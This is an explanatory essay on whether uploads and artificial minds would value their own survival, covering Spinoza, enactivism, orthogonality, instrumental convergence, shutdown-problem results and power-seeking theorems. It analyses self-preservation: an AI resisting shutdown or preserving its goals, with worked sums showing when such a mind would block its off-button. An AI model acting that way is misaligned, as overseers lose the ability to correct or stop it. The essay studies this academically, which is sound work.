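# Whether survival and reproduction will remain fundamental goals for posthuman minds

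## What would it mean for survival or reproduction to be a fundamental goal?

Every known living thing descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, and most animals behave in ways that tend to keep them alive and produce offspring. People who forecast the far future often extend this pattern to minds that do not exist yet, expecting that uploaded humans or advanced artificial intelligences will want to go on existing and make more of themselves, whatever else they want. Philosophers and economists have argued over that expectation for more than twenty years, partly because it depends on facts about future minds that nobody can yet check, and partly because people use the word "goal" for quite different claims.

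### Posthuman minds

A posthuman mind is one that descends from humans, or that humans have built, and has capacities far greater than those of any present human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) gives the standard definition of a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. These capacities are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion.

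The philosopher David Roden thought this tied the idea too closely to improvement. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he pointed out that our descendants might lose some capacities, perhaps even the ability to think in sentences, while gaining others for which we have no concepts. He also proposed a notion of "wide descent", under which humanity's descendants include artificial intelligences, synthetic organisms and uploaded minds as well as biological children. A wide descendant can therefore owe its existence to humans without inheriting any of their genes or desires.

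Uploads and AI are the two main kinds of posthuman mind. An upload, or emulation, is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, the model might write about fearing death because the diarist did, whereas an emulation would contain whatever in the diarist's brain produced the fear.

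Nobody has uploaded a person. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined later virtual-fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* He concluded that no one had uploaded even a fly, because a wiring diagram records how many connections run between two neurons but omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a human emulation is plausible within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

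An AI need not be modelled on a human mind, so we can't infer its goals from our own. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an uploaded human mind might inherit the original person's motives, although scanning or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even an evolved alien would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

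### Three claims about what a mind wants

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something the agent wants as a means to a final goal. The two can produce the same behaviour for a long time, but one can tell them apart by imagining a case in which pursuing the goal no longer helps to achieve anything else.

Suppose the owners of the mind that calculates pi plan to delete it and give the job to an unrelated machine that works twice as fast. If the mind wants only digits, it has no objection, because the new machine will produce more of them. If it also wants survival for its own sake, it has a reason to object no matter how many digits the new machine produces. But if the owners planned to delete the mind without replacing it, both versions would have a reason to resist, and they would behave alike.

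Bostrom thinks that agents with human-like motives usually place some final value on their own survival, but that designers could build artificial agents that place none on it. Such agents would still have instrumental reasons to survive in a fairly wide range of conditions. Bostrom is wary of calling these reasons "drives", because a person can have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without feeling any urge to do so.

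A forecaster might be making either of two claims about what posthuman minds will want. The final-goal claim is that they will want survival or reproduction for its own sake. The instrumental claim is that they will want it as a means to something else. The selection claim, by contrast, is that over time the population of minds will consist mostly of kinds that last and multiply, whatever their goals are.

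Only the final-goal claim makes survival a fundamental goal in the strict sense. But people also call a goal fundamental when nearly every agent would have reason to adopt it, which is the instrumental claim, or when evolution seems to have given it to every creature, which is really the selection claim. Someone who argues that evolution produced animals that struggle to live, and that advanced minds will therefore treasure their lives, has moved from a claim about populations to a claim about final goals. That step may be a good one, but it needs an argument.

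### Selection without genes or desires

Selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable differences affect how many copies or offspring its members leave. The best-known statement of what it requires comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's scheme in *The Units of Selection* (1970) to variation among individuals, differences in their rates of survival and reproduction, and a correlation between parents and offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith refined this in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), defining evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to heritable variation among its members that causes them to reproduce at different rates.

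Genes do not appear in either version. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents through culture. The resemblance need not be close. According to Godfrey-Smith, it is enough, other things being equal, for parents and offspring to be more alike than randomly chosen members of different generations. The variation need not be random either, so selection can act on a lineage (a mind together with its copies, offspring and designed successors) even when minds deliberately design their successors. The designs must differ, resemble their designers, and differ in how many further successors they produce. Selection may then explain less of the result than design does.

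Selection does not require desires either. Lewontin described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which replicated faster than the original. With a chemical that slows RNA synthesis, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes; without the chemical, both doubled every minute. At the slowed rates, the ratio of mutants to originals would grow about 40,000-fold in an hour, although RNA molecules want nothing. Selection does not even require a struggle over scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

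The quantity that matters in such cases is fitness: how fast a type increases relative to its rivals in a given environment. It is tempting to define fitness as the number of offspring each individual leaves, but a case from Godfrey-Smith shows why that fails. Individuals of type A split in two every day, and individuals of type B split in two every second day. Each individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring. To find how fast each type grows, one solves the equation

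1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

where λ is the factor by which the type multiplies per day, l(x) is the chance of living to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. For type A the equation becomes 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2. For type B it becomes 1 = 2/λ², so λ is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Starting from one individual each, ten days produce 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B. Speed alone makes the difference, which is worth remembering for minds that exist as software. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, observed that uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and that the copies would need no childhood.

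Selection on a trait requires that the trait help cause the difference in reproduction. If the minds that copy themselves fastest also happen to love chess, a love of chess will spread even though it did not help them reproduce. Inheritance can cancel selection. Godfrey-Smith describes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which richer individuals have more offspring and wealth runs strongly in families, yet the next generation is exactly as rich as the last because offspring tend to be a little poorer than their parents. Value drift, an unintended change in the final goals of a mind or lineage over time, could offset selection for a goal in the same way.

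A population can change even if nobody in it reproduces. If some individuals resist disease better than others, the frail die off and the robust make up a growing share of those left. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling. He excludes it from his definition of natural selection, though he regards the boundary as partly a matter of choice. Posthuman minds that never copied themselves would still be subject to culling, and cautious ones would make up a growing share as reckless ones perished.

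### Inherited habits and the calculation of fitness

If selection has shaped animals for so long, one might expect them to aim at leaving descendants. Contraception is the plainest evidence that people mostly do not. Human ancestors who wanted sex and looked after their infants left more descendants than those who did neither, and the desires passed down. For most of human history, wanting sex was enough to produce children. Contraception breaks the connection, and people who use it go on satisfying the desire while avoiding the result that explains why they have it. (Birth rates have fallen in much of the world.)

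Bostrom pointed out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, and a woman with the same aim would become an egg donor. Few people do this, because few have any great desire for reproductive success in the abstract. They want to have sex, raise children and do many other things.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors leave descendants, and an animal executes it whatever its current surroundings. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they argue that natural selection cannot fit an individual's behaviour to the specific situation it is in. Selection works through what succeeded in the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence,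 illustrates this with taste buds in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. Their taste buds have not adjusted since, and the same liking now leads them to ice cream.

This blocks a quick inference from the selection claim to the final-goal claim, but may not always do so. The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values*, agrees that evolution has so far left humans with "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". These had roughly the same effects as a wish for many descendants, at least in the environments where selection took place. Hanson predicts that with enough further selection our descendants, biological or artificial, will know that they simply value having more descendants. A mind that held this aim explicitly could work out how to serve it in environments its ancestors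 never met, where old habits would fail to serve it. The argument supplies the step missing from the quick inference, but it depends heavily on there being enough further selection.

### What might survive

Today, a human being's body, experience, memory and character normally end together, so we seldom need to ask which of them the person wanted to keep. Copying would allow some of them to continue after others had ended.

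An elderly mathematician might choose to become an upload. The methods that Zanichelli and colleagues describe for mapping a brain's wiring destroy the brain, because technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them. If the emulation worked, the mathematician's body would be gone, but their memories, skills and character would continue. Philosophers of personal identity disagree about whether the same stream of experience would also continue, so that the mathematician would wake up inside the computer.

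Suppose the emulation copies itself, the copies edit themselves into specialists, and the specialists design successors. A century later, perhaps no mind remembers the mathematician or has anything of the old character, but the lineage survives. If the lineage instead dies out, and an unrelated AI takes up the same unsolved problems out of the same love of them, then only a set of values has survived.

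Bostrom argues that preserving their values may matter most to software agents. An agent's present goals are more likely to be achieved if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. It has much less reason to protect one body or one running program if it can switch bodies and make exact duplicates of itself. Such agents might also trade memories and skills so freely that it would make most sense to tell them apart by their final values. Continuity of goals would then be a key part of what survival meant for them.

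Reproduction also becomes hard to define. A copy of a mind stored in case of accident looks like a means of survival, but if the same copy runs alongside the original, it looks like offspring. Unlike a human child, though, it begins with all of its parent's memories.

### The question

To be precise, the question therefore has to name a kind of mind and a thing that might last or multiply, such as a body, a stream of experience, a psychological pattern, a lineage or a set of values. We can then ask whether minds of that kind would want the thing to last or multiply for its own sake, whether they would want this only as a means to something else, or whether selection would favor minds for which it does last or multiply, regardless of what they want. The answers can differ. An upload might dread the end of its stream of experience but care nothing for its lineage, while an AI might accept deletion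 calmly as long as something else continued to act on its values.

An assumption that posthuman minds will seek to survive or reproduce could rest on any of the three claims, each of which has different requirements. The final-goal claim requires a source for the goal: a human template that passes it on, a designer who puts it in, a long history of selection of the kind Hanson describes, or some proof that nothing could be a mind without caring about its own continuation. The instrumental claim requires only that a mind have a final goal concerning the future and that its continued existence would help achieve that goal. It fails whenever a replacement would do better. The selection claim doesn't depend on what any mind wants, but it requires a population with heritable differences that affect survival or copying, and enough time for those differences to change the population's makeup. A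 single mind without rivals or copies would not meet these requirements, and neither would a society that kept every lineage growing at the same rate.

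## Does having a mind require caring about staying alive?

If nothing can be a mind without caring about its own continuation, then survival will remain a final goal for every posthuman mind, whatever its ancestry or its designers' intentions. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Baruch Spinoza tried to derive a similar claim from what it is to be a thing at all. More recent philosophers and scientists have tried to derive it from what it is to be alive.

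### Spinoza's striving and Nietzsche's objection

In the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza holds that each thing strives, as far as its power allows, to persevere in its being. He calls this striving *conatus* and identifies it with the thing's essence. This applies to stones and trees as well as people, because Spinoza thought humans follow the same laws as the rest of nature. He describes human desire as this striving together with an awareness of it.

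The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) reconstructs Spinoza's argument that all things strive to continue existing. Spinoza took it as self-evident that only an external cause can destroy a thing, so anything that seems to destroy itself must really be at least two things with opposed natures. He also held that every particular thing is a form of God's power, so nothing is wholly inert. Since a thing's power must go somewhere and can't go towards its own destruction, Spinoza concluded that it goes towards the thing's continuation.

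A lit candle and a time bomb seem to contradict Spinoza's claim that nothing destroys itself. He could deny that either is really a single thing, or look for a less obvious external cause. The last step of his argument is harder to repair, because a thing that does not strive to destroy itself may be striving for something other than its own survival. For example, a mind that wants only digits of pi puts all its power into calculating them.

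Some scholars close the gap by reading Spinoza's doctrine of *conatus* as a principle of inertia: a thing stays in its present state unless something else acts on it. His wording supports this reading, since *conatus* was a technical term in the physics of his time for a body's tendency to move. But if a stone satisfies the principle, we can't infer from it what a mind wants. Spinoza also needed more than inertia, because he thought people actively change their states to know more and live with greater force.

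Spinoza did not think that everyone consciously aims at survival. He described greedy people who think only of profit and ambitious people who think only of esteem, and called both conditions kinds of madness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as saying that most people consciously desire their own preservation most of the time, to the extent that they are rational. On this view, a very rational posthuman mind would strongly want to survive. But this prediction has the same gap as the original argument, because a mind that calculates pi could be perfectly rational while caring only about digits.

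Friedrich Nietzsche thought Spinoza had mistaken a result for an aim. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he wrote that a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only a frequent, indirect result. He argued this partly because he thought a separate drive for self-preservation was superfluous. Organisms grow and use up their strength in ways that endanger them, which a drive for self-preservation does not explain. A drive to expand one's power would explain both these risks and why a creature in distress turns to protecting itself.

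In *Moral physiology and vivisection of the soul*, Dunkle (2018) argues that Nietzsche was attacking an older and more widespread view than Darwin's, that all the parts of an organism work together to maintain the whole. Commentators often assume that his target was Darwin. Kant held this older view, and so did physiologists who agreed on little else. Nietzsche had been reading the zoologist William Henry Rolph, who argued from the behaviour of simple organisms, beginning with how they feed, that they struggle to acquire more and not merely to exist.

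Nietzsche's own "will to power" is a sweeping claim about all life, and it gives us no better reason to expect a particular drive in a machine. But his objection doesn't depend on it. As the examples of contraception and ice cream showed, desires can spread because they led to survival or offspring, even if they aren't desires for either.

### From metabolism to concern

Philosophers such as Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo argue that things can matter only to a system that must keep remaking itself, as living things do through metabolism. They have developed this argument within enactivism, the view that minds arise from the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. The modern argument owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who published *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966.

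Unlike a stone, an organism lasts only by replacing what it is made of. A cell takes in food, builds its own components from it (including the membrane that holds them together) and expels the waste. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this process *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-production". If it stops for long, the cell ceases to exist. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence", a line the neuroscientist Anil Seth quotes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025).

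Enactivists call such an existence precarious, and they think precariousness brings value into the world. Sugar is just a molecule until a cell needs it to survive, and then it is good for that cell. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes a similar argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). A thirsty animal will travel far to find water, and even a bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food around it falls, whereas a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself.

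Heylighen then explains how more complex values could develop from this beginning. Natural selection would eventually remove animals that ate poisonous berries, but an animal that finds bitter things disgusting will spit the berry out before it dies. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for selection by death. Later mechanisms let animals respond to danger further in advance. Pain makes an animal withdraw from a thorn bush, while sight and imagination let it avoid the bush altogether. Heylighen sees human reflection and choice as late additions to the same system.

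This is a plausible account of where animal values came from, but it doesn't yet show that a system that maintains itself wants to survive. A terminally ill patient may sincerely want to die while their body keeps maintaining itself by pumping blood, clotting wounds and killing bacteria.

An enactivist could reply that the body's concern is the basic kind and that the patient's wish developed from it. But "concern" in that basic sense means only that some conditions help the system continue, others do not, and the system responds to the difference, which is true even of a bacterium. A forecaster who says that posthuman minds will want to survive usually means that they would object to a plan to delete them, or give up something else they value to prevent it. Having the bacterium's kind of concern does not imply that a mind would do either.

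Heylighen's argument also combines metabolism with a history of natural selection, and future technology might separate the two. A chemist could assemble a self-producing cell that had no ancestors, and programs without metabolism could copy themselves and compete. Only the cell would care about staying alive if that concern comes from metabolism, but the programs might come to care if it comes from selection.

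### Machines with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed giving machines a stake in their own existence. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they say engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent "should hold its own meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do through homeostasis, which keeps the body's internal state within limits that allow life.

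Man and Damasio's robots would be soft and easily damaged. Sensors embedded in the skin would detect a cut, and the robot would evaluate the damage with something equivalent to a feeling. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio expect such a robot to discover basic goals and values for itself and to solve problems its designers did not foresee. They also suggest giving it empathy so that its interest in survival does not make it dangerous.

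Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a small version of the idea in *Need is All You Need*. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. "Ingesting" a digit from 5 to 9 raised the rate, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals, the program tried the new rate on a simulated version of the network and accepted the digit only if this version did better on recent images. A network that misread a digit could therefore damage its own ability to learn.

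The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of pairs of digits, so that every image of a zero might, for example, count as a nine. When they made a swap every 100 images, the accuracy of an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate fell to near chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. With no swaps, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate.

Vulnerability can thus help a learner cope with rapid change, although Man and colleagues did not compare their method with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically. Their experiment also includes a network that is not vulnerable, which still learns the task and does slightly better when conditions are stable. It is also unclear whether the vulnerable network has survival as a final goal. Its program compares accuracy scores and changes the learning rate when doing so raises the score, and the researchers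 chose accuracy as the standard.

Other researchers are trying to specify precariousness as an engineering requirement. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) counts an artificial system as precarious if it regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity. These conditions must be able to fail, depend partly on what the system does, and affect how it behaves later. According to the paper, some existing artificial systems meet this definition, but language agents without bodies do not. If so, a posthuman mind need not be biological to have something to lose. But self-concern then looks like a feature that designers can include or leave out, which we would not expect if every mind had to have it.

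### Consciousness and the living body

Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) makes a related argument about consciousness. He thinks of perception as the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain also makes such guesses about the inside of the body, mainly to control it. If it can predict blood oxygen or heart rate, it can keep them where they need to be. On this theory, moods and emotions present things as going well or badly because they come from predictions that help keep the body alive. Seth traces the same self-regulation down into single cells, and suspects that only living things can be conscious.

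Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument that consciousness needs life, and that most of his colleagues disagree. He takes the idea seriously partly because everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. That is true, but all those creatures share one evolutionary history, so we can't tell from the pattern whether consciousness needs life or merely arose in living things on Earth. Johannes Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth also allows that a system could be alive in the relevant sense without being made of carbon compounds.

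Seth's theory, even if correct, does not imply that every intelligence cares about staying alive. Seth distinguishes intelligence (what a system can do) from consciousness (what it is like to be that system). He accepts that AI systems are arguably intelligent already and will become more so, whether or not they are conscious. His theory would imply that a digital posthuman mind could be enormously capable without feeling anything, including fear of its own end.

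### Intelligence without metabolism

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis conflicts with the idea that every intelligence must value survival. It holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might not be able to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

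Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume is right, a mind could know everything about its own approaching deletion and not care. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume, since even if beliefs can supply motives, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh those motives. He also discusses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be good at planning, and so could a mind that was indifferent to its own existence.

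Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. It allows minds that value survival above everything as well as minds that don't value it at all, and it doesn't tell us which kind people will build. (Whether a mind that gave its survival no final value would still protect itself as a means to other ends is a separate question.)

Heylighen grants that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are remarkably intelligent, but they do not produce their own components or seek out their own electricity. Data centre staff and hardware keep them running, and if the power failed, they would stop.

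Heylighen replies that such a system has no goals or concerns of its own. It produces answers rather than itself, and it takes its goals from its users. Training gives it "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. Enactivists have made a similar argument about conversation. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that language models lack true linguistic agency, so people must do more to sustain a conversation with them than with another person.

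If enactivists mean that we should reserve the word "mind" for systems with concerns of their own, they may be right that every mind cares about continuing to exist. But this would be true by definition, and we couldn't use it to predict the behavior of a system that falls outside the definition but is capable enough to run a laboratory or an army. To predict that posthuman intelligences will care about survival, enactivists must also claim that a system without its own concerns could not become that capable.

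Heylighen comes closest to arguing that a mind must care about staying alive when he rejects orthogonality. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. Nobody could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An intelligent system therefore needs some way to ignore almost everything, and in animals, values do this by marking what is relevant to survival. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values cannot be fully separate.

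A chess program has to identify which moves affect its chances of winning, not its own survival. Heylighen explains that language models, which have no body to maintain, learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and in doing so absorb human judgements about what matters. So a system can derive its standards of relevance from creatures that had to stay alive, even if it doesn't have to itself.

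People have written a great deal about not wanting to die, so a model that learns human values from text could also learn to value its own survival. Heylighen would presumably count this as an acquired preference, but if it lasted and guided what the system did, the system would be about as hard to switch off as one with an innate preference for survival.

Uploads raise the same problem more sharply. Suppose that the elderly mathematician who became an emulation had always been afraid of death. An accurate emulation would also try to avoid death, for example by pleading with the technicians not to delete it, even though it had no metabolism to maintain. Seth doubts that the emulation would feel anything, and an enactivist might deny that its fear was about anything at stake for the program, but it would behave the same way even if they were right.

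## Would a mind with other goals protect itself anyway?

A mind that has no fear of death might still resist shutdown because being shut down would stop it from achieving its other goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) restates it with a machine that always takes whatever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. The machine does not care about itself, but if it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it, it has a strong incentive to stay in working order. Omohundro thought that most highly capable systems would also have incentives to protect their current goals and gather resources, and he called these tendencies "basic AI drives".

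Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such goals to stopping for fuel, which almost all drivers need to do wherever they are going.

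### When staying on helps

The argument applies only to agents with a final goal that extends into the future. Some goals require the agent's own presence by definition. If a mind wants to watch a volcano for ten years, any earlier shutdown sets the goal back, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point about all goals that need a span of continued operation. Most goals, though, concern an outcome that somebody else might bring about, so the argument covers them only if the agent's future actions would make a difference that nobody else would make. The agent must also still have the goal when the time comes to act, and understand its situation well enough to see that survival would help.

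Even if survival would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not pursue it if that means giving up something it values more. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point about agents with several goals in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Both philosophers conclude that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that survival would be useful to an agent, which is fairly easy to show, with the claim that the agent will pursue survival, which depends on everything else it wants and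 on its alternatives.

### What a successor is worth

Imagine a mind whose only final goal is that a certain forest should still be standing in a hundred years. If the mind keeps running, the chance of this is 0.9. Its owners are considering whether to switch it off. We can measure how useful the mind's survival is to its goal by a subtraction:

value of survival = P(forest stands if the mind runs) − P(forest stands if the mind stops)

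The answer depends on who looks after the forest next.

| If the mind stops | Chance that the forest stands | Value of the mind's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes over | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| An equally good successor takes over | 0.9 | 0 |
| A better successor takes over | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Like the mind that wants only digits of pi, this mind has a strong reason to resist being switched off if nothing would replace it. If a better successor is ready, it has a reason to help its owners switch it off. If the successor is only as good, it has no reason to prefer either outcome.

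In practice the mind could not be certain what its successor would do. Let q be the probability that the better successor cares about the forest, and suppose that otherwise the forest does as well as it would with nobody in charge. Stopping then gives the forest a chance of 0.95q + 0.5(1 − q), which reaches 0.9 when q is 8/9. The mind should therefore step aside only if it is at least 89% sure that its successor cares about the forest. If a successor with the wrong goals might cut down the trees, reducing the forest's chance to 0.1, the mind would need to be about 94% sure. A mind that places no value on its own survival may therefore still protect itself because it distrusts its successors. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want better versions of itself only to the extent that it can make them share its preferences.

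Resistance also has drawbacks. If fighting its owners would reduce the mind's own chance of saving the forest from 0.9 to 0.45, the mind would do better to accept shutdown, even with nobody to replace it.

In these sums, an action "helps" a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Sharadin (2024) says in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. He doubts that the existing accounts, including the probabilistic one, can support the frightening versions of the thesis. The probabilistic account is enough for the forest example, because we stipulated that the mind has one goal and chooses whatever makes that goal most likely to be achieved.

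The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general result of this kind in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out and criticises. An agent can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices, and cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after the press. So the forest's guardian would block the button if it had no successor and press it if a better guardian would succeed it.

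Thorstad objects that a request to stop can change an agent's preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request also gives the agent information. If the owners ask the guardian to stop because its irrigation scheme is killing the trees, the guardian may lower its estimate of its own usefulness from 0.9 to 0.4, and then it should stop for the forest's sake. An agent that also cared about human wishes would have another reason to comply. Thornley's theorem is still valid, but it doesn't show which agents will want to keep running once they know why someone wants them to stop.

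### Why goals come before the self

The forest example shows why Bostrom expects software agents to put their goals before their own survival. Suppose the owners let the mind choose between being rewritten to care only about selling timber and being deleted and replaced by an equally good guardian that cares about the forest. The forest has a chance of 0.5 at best under the first option and 0.9 under the second, so the mind should choose deletion, judging by its present goal. Bostrom suggests that this ranking seems backwards to us because survival is usually among our final goals.

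There are exceptions. Bostrom notes that a mind may gain by changing its goals if others can inspect them. A mind that nobody trusts to keep a bargain could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let its partners verify the change. A mind might also delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. Or it might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate, which it can achieve only by changing. Gallow describes a stranger case, in which a machine cannot pursue its goal without repeatedly losing it. The machine wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes the machine want to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes it want to press the left one again.

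Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. If the forest's guardian erases its concern for the forest at noon, it has no such goal to neglect afterward. On this view, there is no moment at which the guardian has a goal and fails to take the means to it.

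The objection may be right about what rationality requires, but it is weaker as a prediction of what minds will do. At one minute to noon, erasing the goal gives the forest a chance of 0.5, and keeping it gives 0.9. A mind that chooses by comparing the consequences for its present goal would therefore keep the goal, even if it didn't think abandoning it would be irrational. A mind that considered only the immediate effects of its actions, or that followed rules without aiming at outcomes, would not have this reason to protect its goals. Whether posthuman minds will protect their goals therefore depends on how they make decisions as well as on how intelligent they are.

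### Counting reward functions

Several researchers have tried to prove that survival serves most possible goals, so that we could predict a mind's behaviour without knowing what it wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an environment as a finite set of states. In each state, the agent picks an action that moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The researchers keep the environment fixed and examine what optimal policies do as the rewards vary.

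Suppose an agent can end up in any of three rooms or an "off" state, and must then stay there forever. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four places, and "off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future goes wherever the reward is highest, so it avoids shutdown under three quarters of the assignments. With 999 rooms, it would avoid shutdown under all but one in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any starting set of rewards, at least half of the ways of reassigning them among the states favour ending up somewhere other than a given terminal state.

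They also define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could expect to do from there, averaged over reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other place has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Being alive has more power in this sense because it lets the agent choose.

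The researchers illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, a ghost will kill the player if the player goes left, ending the game. Going elsewhere keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although hardly any resemble the game's real scoring system.

The proof about shutdown assumes an optimal agent in a finite world whose state it can fully observe. It also assumes that the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward and ignores rewards collected on the way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely meet these conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the result to agents that are not optimal, as long as changing some parameter, such as their utility function, can redirect them from one outcome to another.

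The assumption that all reassignments count equally is harder to relax. As Turner and colleagues point out, designers do not scatter rewards over states at random. Thorstad argues that the counting is of little use for predicting how any actual agent will behave, and illustrates this with a problem called Dreamland. It replaces the "off" state with a huge network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who accepts this prediction should also think that engineers could neutralise dangerous agents by telling them about Dreamland. One could reply that a clever agent would regard all those states as much the same, but that means giving up counting states as a guide to what agents want.

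The same difficulty arises for shutdown. In Pac-Man it makes sense to treat death as a single state that never changes, because the game is over. But the forest keeps growing or burning after its guardian shuts down. If the model includes the state of the forest, shutdown leads to many possible futures, and counting futures no longer automatically favours staying on.

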